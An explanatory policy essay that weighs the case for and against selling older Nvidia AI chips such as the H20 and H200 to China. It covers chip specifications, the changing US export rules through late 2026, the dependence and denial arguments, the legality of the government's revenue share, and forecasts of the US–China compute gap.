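# Should the United States sell China older AI chips to keep it dependent on American technology?

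## The chips and the changing export rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted, but never completely banned, the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Since the summer of 2025 the main dispute has been over whether American companies, above all Nvidia, should be free to sell Chinese buyers chips somewhat behind the best. Most people on both sides want the United States to lead in AI. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep building on American technology, and that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will lose customers they need (the dependence argument). Opponents argue that China's AI companies are short of computing power, or compute, and that every chip sold to them narrows the American lead (the denial argument). Sales may well have both effects, in which case much depends on how powerful the chips are and how many the rules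 allow.

### What an AI chip does

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by running huge amounts of text through the model, and inference uses the finished numbers to produce answers. Both require chips to multiply large tables of numbers, and a chip's processing power and memory bandwidth limit how fast it can do this. Processing power is measured in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor can deliver numbers to it, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s).

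Training depends mostly on processing power, because the chip handles a lot of text at once and uses each weight many times per fetch from memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tight controls, describes the two stages of inference. In "prefill," the chip reads the user's whole input together, and processing power is again the usual limit. In "decode," it writes the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chip must read the weights from memory again but does very little arithmetic with each one, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory.

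For example, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100, with 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, can read all the weights about 48 times a second. It has to read them once for each token it writes for a single user, so it can write at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. When it serves many users together, each read produces a token for every user, and with enough users processing power becomes the limit again.

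Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, has the model generate large numbers of trial answers, and developers use models to write training text for other models. Both are inference work, as the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* points out, so a chip that is good only at inference still helps developers build new models.

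### Five chips compared

US regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. Arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less precise. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while its older Hopper chips need at least 8 bits. Huawei's Ascend 910 supports 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) common in AI, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The table below uses 16-bit arithmetic because all five chips support it.

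| Chip | 16-bit processing power (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte | Price where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 37 | about $11,500 to buy |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 206 | $1.22–2.05 an hour to rent |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 268 | 8.0 | 281 | $2.26–3.00 an hour to rent |
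| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 3.2 | 235 | – |

The figures in the H200 and B300 rows come from two pages by the research firm SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA H200 SXM* and *NVIDIA B300*. The H100's speed and bandwidth come from *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on Ascend programming that uses the Nvidia chip for comparison. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the 910C's TPP as 12,032, which we divided by 16 to get 752 TFLOP/s. *AMLA* (2025) describes the 910C's memory.

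The H20's specifications are the hardest to confirm. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer, 12150073, could find no official data sheet and was told to try the sales team. The table's 16-bit speed is half the 296 TFLOP/s that the Institute for Progress lists for 8-bit work, because Hopper chips run 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed. The memory figures are the commonly reported ones.

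Published ratios of the H200's speed to the H20's differ, and the way Nvidia presents its numbers is one likely source of confusion. Nvidia's H200 page lists 3,958 TFLOP/s for FP8, and its H100 data sheet has the same figure with an asterisk. That figure assumes "sparsity", meaning the chip skips multiplications by zero in specially pruned models. The speed without sparsity, called "dense", is half that, 1,979. Dividing the sparse figure by the H20's dense speed of 296 gives a ratio above 13, while comparing the two dense speeds gives 6.7. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives "over six times", which is consistent with 6.7. The Institute for Progress gives "almost 6x", although the figures in its own appendix also produce 6.7. It may have meant the difference between the two chips' speeds, which is 5.7 times the H20's speed.

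For training, it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100 or H200 on paper, before counting the overhead of connecting the extra chips. In decode, however, the H20 outperforms the H100. Its memory is about 19% faster, and the reported gains in inference are almost the same size. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), writing for SemiAnalysis, put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports 20% more tokens per second at peak.

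That advantage has limits that the 20% figure doesn't reflect. The "operations per byte" column shows how much arithmetic a chip can do in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. With 16-bit weights, decode needs roughly one operation per byte for each user in the batch, so an H20 runs out of processing power at around 37 simultaneous users and an H100 at nearly 300. These estimates ignore the memory each conversation takes up, which also matters. The H20 is strong at writing answers for small batches of users but much weaker at reading long inputs or serving very large batches.

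The H200 has no such weakness. It has the H100's full processing power, with more and faster memory. Nvidia reports that it runs inference on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, in a test where the extra memory let the H200 run batches four times as large. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 delivers 70% as much FP8 processing power per dollar as the B300 and about the same bandwidth per dollar. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. Since then, the H200 has fallen further behind Nvidia's newest chips, as Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is now in full production.

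Huawei's 910C, its best chip of 2025, falls between the H20 and the H200. Its rated processing power is about three quarters of the H100's, but researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, put its actual performance at 60% of an H100's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The rated figures are in some dispute, because CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, holds that Huawei cut the 910C's specifications back to those of the older 910B, possibly because of manufacturing trouble. Huawei's flagship for 2026 is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the version with stronger memory, which has 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, for the last quarter of the year.

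The argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology rests largely on the difficulty of switching away from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. CUDA includes a way of writing programs for Nvidia's chips, along with compilers and libraries of ready-made routines that developers have built on since 2007. Code written for CUDA does not run directly on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has its own equivalent, CANN, and an adapter that lets PyTorch, the most common programming framework for AI, pass its operations to CANN. Much ordinary model code can therefore move to Ascend, but the specialized parts need rewriting. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users. Its Ascend version is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original and only partly matches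 the CUDA version's features, to a degree that varies by release.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. They cut off China's access to high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100, then two years old. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a slightly modified H100, in China until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls a year later.

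The tightened controls restricted chips based on their TPP and "performance density", which relates TPP to the chip's area, but set no limit on memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore cut the H20's processing power, keep its memory fast, and still ship it. Patel and colleagues reported on November 9, 2023, about two weeks after the rule's publication, that Nvidia already had samples.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025. According to an editor's note in *The H20 Problem*, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the exports conflicted with a restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers. In July 2025, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments and cleared its rival AMD to sell a comparable chip, the MI308. The administration later required a 15% payment to the government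 as a condition.

The administration kept Blackwell chips off limits, deciding in November 2025 against exporting the B30A, a proposed chip with about half the B300's performance. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to China, with 25% going to the government. ABC News reports in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) that the offer covered only "approved customers."

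BIS put the announcement into legal form on January 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse. The new rule promises case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, provided they were already on sale in the United States. This is permission to apply with some prospect of success, and BIS can still refuse. The applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

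- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users;
- the total processing power of the product sent to China and Macau will stay within 50% of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will have remote access to them;
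- the recipient screens its customers, and the applicant has described its physical security and listed any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

A recipient that rents out the chips also needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the license does not name.

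The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the H100 also qualifies. The B300 exceeds both limits. Its TPP is about 54,000, because the calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest result, in this case 4-bit. The same calculation gives the B30A a TPP of roughly 27,000, which would put it over the processing power limit. The rule covers only exports from the United States. Chips exported to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first.

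During 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to Chinese companies' use of chips outside China. On May 31 its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for advanced chips wherever it operates, a requirement dating from November 2023. A Chinese company could still rent American chips, using them over the internet in a data center that someone else owned in a third country.

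The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote access to GPUs in mid-November, effective November 19, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 220 B300s, and linked data centers count together. Data centers that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

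The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters or parent companies. It also rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the remote-access control as applying to data centers inside the embargoed countries. The law firm's reading that it applies worldwide fits better with BIS's announcement, which refers to data centers in third countries.

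### What may be sold in December 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. No change to the export rules had been reported by December 5, and none of the November changes listed by Morrison Foerster alters the January policy on direct sales to China.

An American company may sell the H200, the H100 or AMD's MI325X to a civilian buyer in China if BIS grants a license under the January conditions. Much older chips, such as Nvidia's V100, need no license.

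The H20 falls far below both January limits, but Nvidia made it for China and sells very few in the United States. Because the export allowance is half of a chip's American sales, it would cover almost no H20s. The chip's legal route is presumably still the separate licensing that the administration promised in July 2025.

The presumption of denial remains for the B300 and other Blackwell chips, and for Chinese companies that want to buy any of the controlled chips for their operations abroad. Those companies can rent the chips there without a license only below the November threshold.

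## The arguments for selling and for refusing

The best-known advocates of selling older chips to China are Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar when H20 sales resumed. Their opponents include former officials of both the Trump and Biden administrations, members of Congress from both parties, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

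### The dependence argument

Huang, Lutnick and Sacks each made part of the argument, and the chip industry supplied the rest. In order, the steps are:

1. Developers write for CUDA. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that building on CUDA first is "incredibly smart", because it supports every programming framework and every major cloud company runs Nvidia's machines. The Transcript Desk, in *Jensen Huang*, published the exchange.
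2. Switching is costly. According to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), a set of notes on the same interview, Huang compared Nvidia's position to that of x86 and ARM, the instruction sets of most personal computers and phones. Both have lasted for decades because so much software already runs on them. A company that gives up a computing market, in his view, can't get back in.
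3. Sales keep Chinese developers on the platform. On July 15, 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, reported. A longer version in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* has Lutnick adding that the aim is to stay "one step ahead of what they can build".
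4. Huawei loses customers and revenue. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" on the same day and said it was important to take market share from Huawei, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*.
5. Nvidia spends the proceeds on research. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, put the general case for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. About three quarters of American chip companies' sales in 2023 were abroad, and the companies invest a significant part of that money at home. Flynn was describing sales to the whole world, and AI chips for China are only a part of those.

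Huang also told Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first (Ray Data Co, *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript*, 2026). DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to use, so a model tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips would give people in other countries a reason to buy them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the same worry in August 2025, saying, "We do not want the standard to become Chinese" (Fortune, 2025).

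Huang has held this position as the politics changed. In October 2025 he said that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and called it a mistake not to have them build on American technology, according to Fortune (2025). On December 1, 2026, he told two House committees that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, and warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports.

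Two days later, Huang (2026) made a milder case to the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, saying that the world should build its AI on American technology and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. Under questioning, he argued that older generations of chips should compete abroad wherever the government permits it. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable".

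At least one independent analyst has been sympathetic to the argument. Introducing Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Ben Thompson wrote that the U.S. approach to chip controls risks both America's and Nvidia's long-term control.

Lutnick tried to reassure Americans that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. That reassurance is hard to reconcile with staying one step ahead of China. A Chinese developer choosing between an H20 and an Ascend has no reason to care how many better chips Americans can buy. The H20 will keep that developer on CUDA only if it is better, cheaper or easier to get than the Chinese chip, and in each case buying it leaves China with more usable compute. The same advantage that creates dependence therefore also adds compute, and supporters of the sale have to show that the dependence outweighs the added compute.

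Lutnick also gave a different reason for the July decision. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025). China had sharply restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and the administration wanted those exports to resume. A trade can serve both sides, so this doesn't refute the dependence argument. But it suggests that Washington saw the H20 as something China wanted, and the decision is weak evidence that officials had weighed the dependence argument on its merits.

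### The denial argument

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The older policy, he said, had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. Lutnick's "one step ahead" is close to the policy Sullivan was giving up. The case for Sullivan's goal also has several steps:

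1. Compute is what China lacks most. Chris McGuire, writing in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, holds that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. That leaves chips as the one place where American policy can slow it down. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, cites Chinese executives who agree about the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money and was the ban on advanced chips.
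2. Huawei can't fill the gap. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made this point in a letter to Lutnick on July 18, 2025, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Nvidia can make H20s on a scale its Chinese rivals cannot, he wrote, so a ban was unlikely simply to move orders to them.
3. Older chips add up. McGuire points out that a data center with enough weaker chips can train the most advanced models.
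4. China would use the compute against American interests. Michael Horowitz, in the same CFR collection, cites research showing that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips. McGuire expects Chinese companies with more chips to build data centers abroad and compete with American cloud providers, which they have not done so far.
5. Sales would not buy loyalty. Allen, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told senators that no American policy could persuade China to give up its effort to do without American chips.

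Amodei's conclusion, in a July 2026 statement that EconoTimes quotes, is that "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

Allen supported the last step with a thought experiment. Suppose the United States offered China as many nuclear submarines as it wanted. China would buy them, take them apart to learn how they work and keep paying its own shipyards to catch up, and nobody would expect the sales revenue to make America safer. This is a good argument against the idea that selling always discourages a rival from developing its own technology. The comparison fits chips less well in one respect, because Huawei's engineers can study an H200 without being able to make one. They would also need manufacturing equipment, and Allen considers the controls on that equipment the most important ones.

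Moolenaar's letter also disputed the "fourth best" defense. He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make for itself "at a relevant scale", not with the better chips Nvidia sold to Americans. He wanted the Commerce Department to set a limit slightly above China's current capability and move it as that capability changed.

Lutnick and Moolenaar would both let China buy chips a little better than it can build, but they differ on what it can build. Lutnick said China was "more than capable" of making its own chips, while Moolenaar counted only what its factories could make in quantity. By Moolenaar's measure, a Chinese chip that matches the H20's specifications doesn't justify selling the H20 if hardly anyone in China can get the Chinese chip.

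### The H200 decision and the bills in Congress

The same disagreement sharpened when the United States approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. McGuire objected that the chip was better than any Huawei planned to make for at least two years. But its rated lead over Huawei's 910C is moderate, at about a third more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth, which is roughly what "one step ahead" would mean. The critics have a stronger argument about volume, because McGuire worried that Nvidia could ship far more H200s than Huawei could ship of its own chips.

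Horowitz saw the approval as a sign that one side was winning an argument inside the administration over how to regard Beijing. He also warned that China might turn the H200 down and hold out for Blackwell. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third contributor to the CFR collection, thought the reversal itself did harm because imposing controls and then relaxing them had pushed China toward self-reliance and shown that Washington would back down under pressure.

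Members of Congress have tried to limit the administration's discretion over chip sales. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, described a package of bills to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on the most capable chips into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and certify certain facts to it before approving sensitive licenses. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to adopt technical measures that detect smuggling. When Feith spoke, neither bill had become law, and the committee was still considering whether to take them up.

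At the same hearing, Flynn opposed the Chip Security Act, arguing that a tracking mandate would feed foreign fears that Washington controls American technology after it is sold. He mentioned European worries about a "kill switch". Nvidia has since taken a voluntary step toward tracking. Huang told the Senate in December that the company had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, although he conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill in the package, is somewhat less urgent since BIS issued its November rule on rented chips.

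### Lock-in when Beijing wants out

Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on whether CUDA keeps users on Nvidia's chips. Patel said a model like DeepSeek's can already run on any maker's chips. Huang answered that a future model might be optimized for Huawei's chips and run worse on American hardware.

Patel also questioned whether Nvidia's largest customers need CUDA. A professor running experiments needs its ready-made routines, but the biggest AI companies write their own low-level code to get the last few percent of performance. OpenAI has Triton, a programming language that can target other makers' chips, and Google and Anthropic mostly use chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Huang replied that Nvidia contributes heavily to Triton, and that researchers who want to invent new methods need a chip as flexible as Nvidia's. This exchange matters for China because the buyers that chip sales are meant to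 keep dependent, such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, are much more similar to OpenAI than to a professor running experiments.

Patel also asked why chips should be different from Teslas and iPhones, which sold well in China without locking anyone in. According to Allen, Tesla began its push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018 and came to buy over 95% of its Shanghai factory's parts locally, from suppliers that now also serve its Chinese rivals. He also cites a news report that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had moved to competitors. But Tesla built a factory and trained a supply chain in China, whereas Nvidia ships finished chips that Chinese suppliers have no part in making. Tesla's experience therefore shows that a foreign leader's presence doesn't stop domestic rivals from growing, but not that selling H200s would create them.

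Beijing can also order a switch away from American technology. Under what Allen calls the 3-5-2 policy, the Communist Party's Central Office told government agencies and many state companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. In 2020, as Huawei prepared to profit from the order, the United States temporarily cut it off from the Taiwanese factories that made its Ascend chips. Allen blames that loss of supply for Huawei's failure to meet demand. If he is right, China stayed with American chips in those years largely because Huawei had too few to sell.

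The best defense of lock-in is that sales might delay China's switch to its own chips by a few years, without preventing it. Even if Beijing ordered the switch, companies would still have to rewrite their code, and the trouble of moving vLLM to Ascend suggests that this takes time even when everyone wants it done. Supporters could say that a few years are worth a lot if AI is advancing quickly, but rapid progress also raises the value of the compute China would get in those years.

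### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Huang also makes the stronger claim that giving up the Chinese market makes China self-sufficient sooner (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began well before the AI chip controls. In 2015, its "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for semiconductors. But Allen grants that American pressure made the drive more urgent. Chinese leaders saw the April 2018 restrictions on the telecom company ZTE as a turning point. The next year the memory chip maker YMTC, which was not yet under any significant American controls, began a campaign to remove American technology. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time.

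Allen distinguishes between China's desire to replace American suppliers and its success in doing so. He cites a Bernstein Research analysis of China's progress toward the 2015 targets and concludes from it that technical and market complexity explained the pace in each part of the industry better than export controls did.

Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told senators that controls can't be what drives China's self-reliance, because China came to lead in solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. He argues that China is struggling in AI chips because it lacks time, tools, know-how and scale, and that loosening the controls would "subsidize" Chinese chipmaking. He also rejects market share in China as a measure of success, since chip sales there could help Chinese companies take business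 from American cloud and model companies elsewhere.

His point about subsidy is persuasive for chipmaking machines, which Chinese factories need directly, but much less so for finished chips. Buying an H200 sends money to Nvidia and gives a Chinese factory nothing to work with. The best reply to Feith is therefore to keep the machines out of China but sell the chips, so that Huawei has to compete for customers at home while it is still struggling to manufacture. Solar panels and drones show that China can build an industry without being provoked, but not that a captive market makes no difference. YMTC's response to a mere threat suggests that controls do affect what companies invest in.

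But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's sales take no customers from it and only add to China's computing power. The sales would hurt Huawei once it had chips to spare, or if investors expected weaker demand and put less money into new factories. Even then, Chinese companies have seen Washington impose, lift and reimpose controls, so they may keep buying from a domestic supplier in case Washington cuts off American chips again.

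### Who stands to gain

Nvidia has an obvious financial stake in selling. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, valued China's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025, and said that October that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero. In her opening remarks in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of putting profit ahead of national security. In a statement published by the committee, she also criticized him for lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before Chinese ones.

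American AI companies have a commercial interest in refusing the sales. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who give their models away, so it benefits when they are short of compute. It would also lose little if Nvidia earned less, because it relies mostly on chips from Google and Amazon. Any company that has trouble buying enough chips gains when a rival bidder is shut out. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but Huang's forecasts about Huawei and Amodei's warnings about Chinese AI both come from people with a commercial stake in the decision.

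### The government's share of the sales

The administration also has a financial interest in the sales. In August 2025 it asked for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China, and that December it asked for 25% for the H200.

Two laws make such payments legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an application for an export license. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has read that ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it barred even a general tax from applying to goods in export transit. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the exporter used. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect, since it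 depends on the value of the chips sold.

One possible defense of the 15% payment was that Nvidia agreed to it, though this is weak if Nvidia had to agree to get the license. Another was that H20s shipped from Asia are not exported from an American state.

For the H200, the administration found a more careful method. It used an import tariff, which on its face is neither a license fee nor a tax on exports. The January rule routes the chips through the United States, so the government can collect its money when they arrive. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's quarterly filing describes a 25% tariff on licensed H200s imported into the United States, and according to ABC News, Trump himself called the payment a tariff. The tariff is based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

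A challenger would argue that the tariff is in effect a charge on exports, collected when the chips enter the country. The chips enter only because the government requires them to before they are exported, and chips for American data centers are exempt. The rate is also the same 25% that Trump had announced as the government's share of the sales. The argument seems serious, but no court appears to have ruled on either payment. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue but little reason to, since it needs the same government to approve its licenses.

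The 25% charge on H200 sales fits badly with both arguments. If H200s in China endanger the United States, the charge doesn't make them any less dangerous. If the sales strengthen the United States by keeping China dependent, the charge works against that goal, because it either raises Nvidia's prices relative to Huawei's or leaves Nvidia with less to spend on research. It also gives the government a reason to approve more licenses, and makes it harder to ask Japan and the Netherlands to give up sales of chipmaking machines for the sake of security.

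The most reasonable defense of the government taking money from these sales is that taxpayers should get something from a sale that officials have already judged safe. This holds only if the Commerce Department decides each application without considering the money and is willing to reject even a very lucrative sale.

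## Estimates of how much computing power the sales add

An American chip sold to China adds to the country's compute only if Chinese chipmakers could not have supplied the buyer instead. Two invented cases show the difference:

- Chinese companies want 3 million chips and Chinese factories can make 1 million. Importing 500,000 raises China's total from 1 million to 1.5 million, and Chinese chipmakers lose no sales.
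- Chinese companies want 1 million chips and Chinese factories can make all of them. Importing 500,000 leaves the total at 1 million, and Chinese chipmakers sell half as many.

A chip that takes a sale from Huawei adds to China's computing power only by the amount it outperforms the Huawei chip it replaces. An H200 bought instead of a Huawei 910C adds about a quarter of an H100's processing power. An H200 bought during a shortage, when no Huawei chip is available, adds the processing power of a full H100. Supporters of the sales can still hope that a customer who buys during a shortage will keep writing software for CUDA, but they can't also count that purchase as a lost sale for Huawei.

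### Why imports add to the total for now

China is currently short of chips, mainly because it doesn't have enough memory. By adding up the memory Huawei can get, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 750,000 of them are the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in, and 80,000 are 950s with newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 240,000 use HBM made in China.

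Processors limit China's AI chip production less than memory does. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, would have enough capacity to no longer limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips. But CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

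Demand is much larger than that. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled Nvidia chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. This is more direct evidence of a shortage of Nvidia chips than of chips in general. If buyers could get enough H200s, they might leave Huawei's Ascend chips unsold, which is the best hope for anyone who wants the sales to hurt Huawei. Beijing can prevent this by telling companies what to buy. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported signs that Beijing would make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign chips meet the remaining demand.

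More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could eventually end the chip shortage. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. Demand will probably have grown by then too, so even this wouldn't guarantee a surplus. Huawei could also increase output by making chips that don't use HBM, although its published plans through 2029 don't include any. A slump in Chinese AI spending would end the shortage sooner.

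### Three forecasts of the gap

The Institute for Progress published its model on December 7, 2025, the day before Trump announced the H200 sales. The model compared the AI compute that American and Chinese companies would produce in 2026. It estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times if there were no exports and no smuggling.

That range reflects different assumptions about arithmetic rather than a margin of error. The low end assumes 8-bit arithmetic, and the high end assumes that American companies make full use of the 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips offer. The institute counted about 70% of American production as capable of 4-bit work, and a B300 runs three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit. Tripling 70% of the total multiplies American compute by 2.4, which raises the low-end figure of 21 to about 50. The institute also assumed that Huawei's chips had no 4-bit mode. The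 Ascend 950 has one, at twice its 8-bit speed, so the high end was somewhat too favorable to the United States.

With unlimited H200 exports, the advantage fell to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in 8-bit terms, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit arithmetic. (The institute's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure. Its main text attaches the first pair to 4-bit use, which must be a slip, because 4-bit arithmetic favors the American side.) The spread within each pair depends mostly on how much China would buy. The institute assumed that:

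- Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells, and get 70% as much compute for it;
- the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies;
- some smuggling of Blackwells would continue;
- where supplies were tight, making H200s for China would use up memory and factory capacity that could have gone into Blackwells for American buyers.

The institute also expected Beijing to let the chips in, because China had no comparable chip and had not restricted the H200. Beijing has since restricted it, so the lowest ratios don't describe current sales, but they remain a reasonable guide to what unlimited sales could do if both governments allowed them. The institute estimates that a Chinese company using H200s could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money.

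The Council on Foreign Relations made its forecast the same month by multiplying the chip specifications in Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans by assumed production. It deliberately set Huawei's production high, at 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Under those assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's chips was 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls while the number of Huawei chips rises fivefold because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. With half as many Huawei chips, which the council considered more likely, the share was under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

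The council then supposed that Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, a number meant to illustrate large-scale sales, not predict them. China could not make that much compute for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. If four large Chinese companies divided the chips equally, each would get 750,000, nearly three times as many as the council estimated were in xAI's Colossus, the largest data center then operating.

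In the most recent estimate, Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million. Huawei's share is just under 4%, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software gets less performance from its chips than Nvidia's does.

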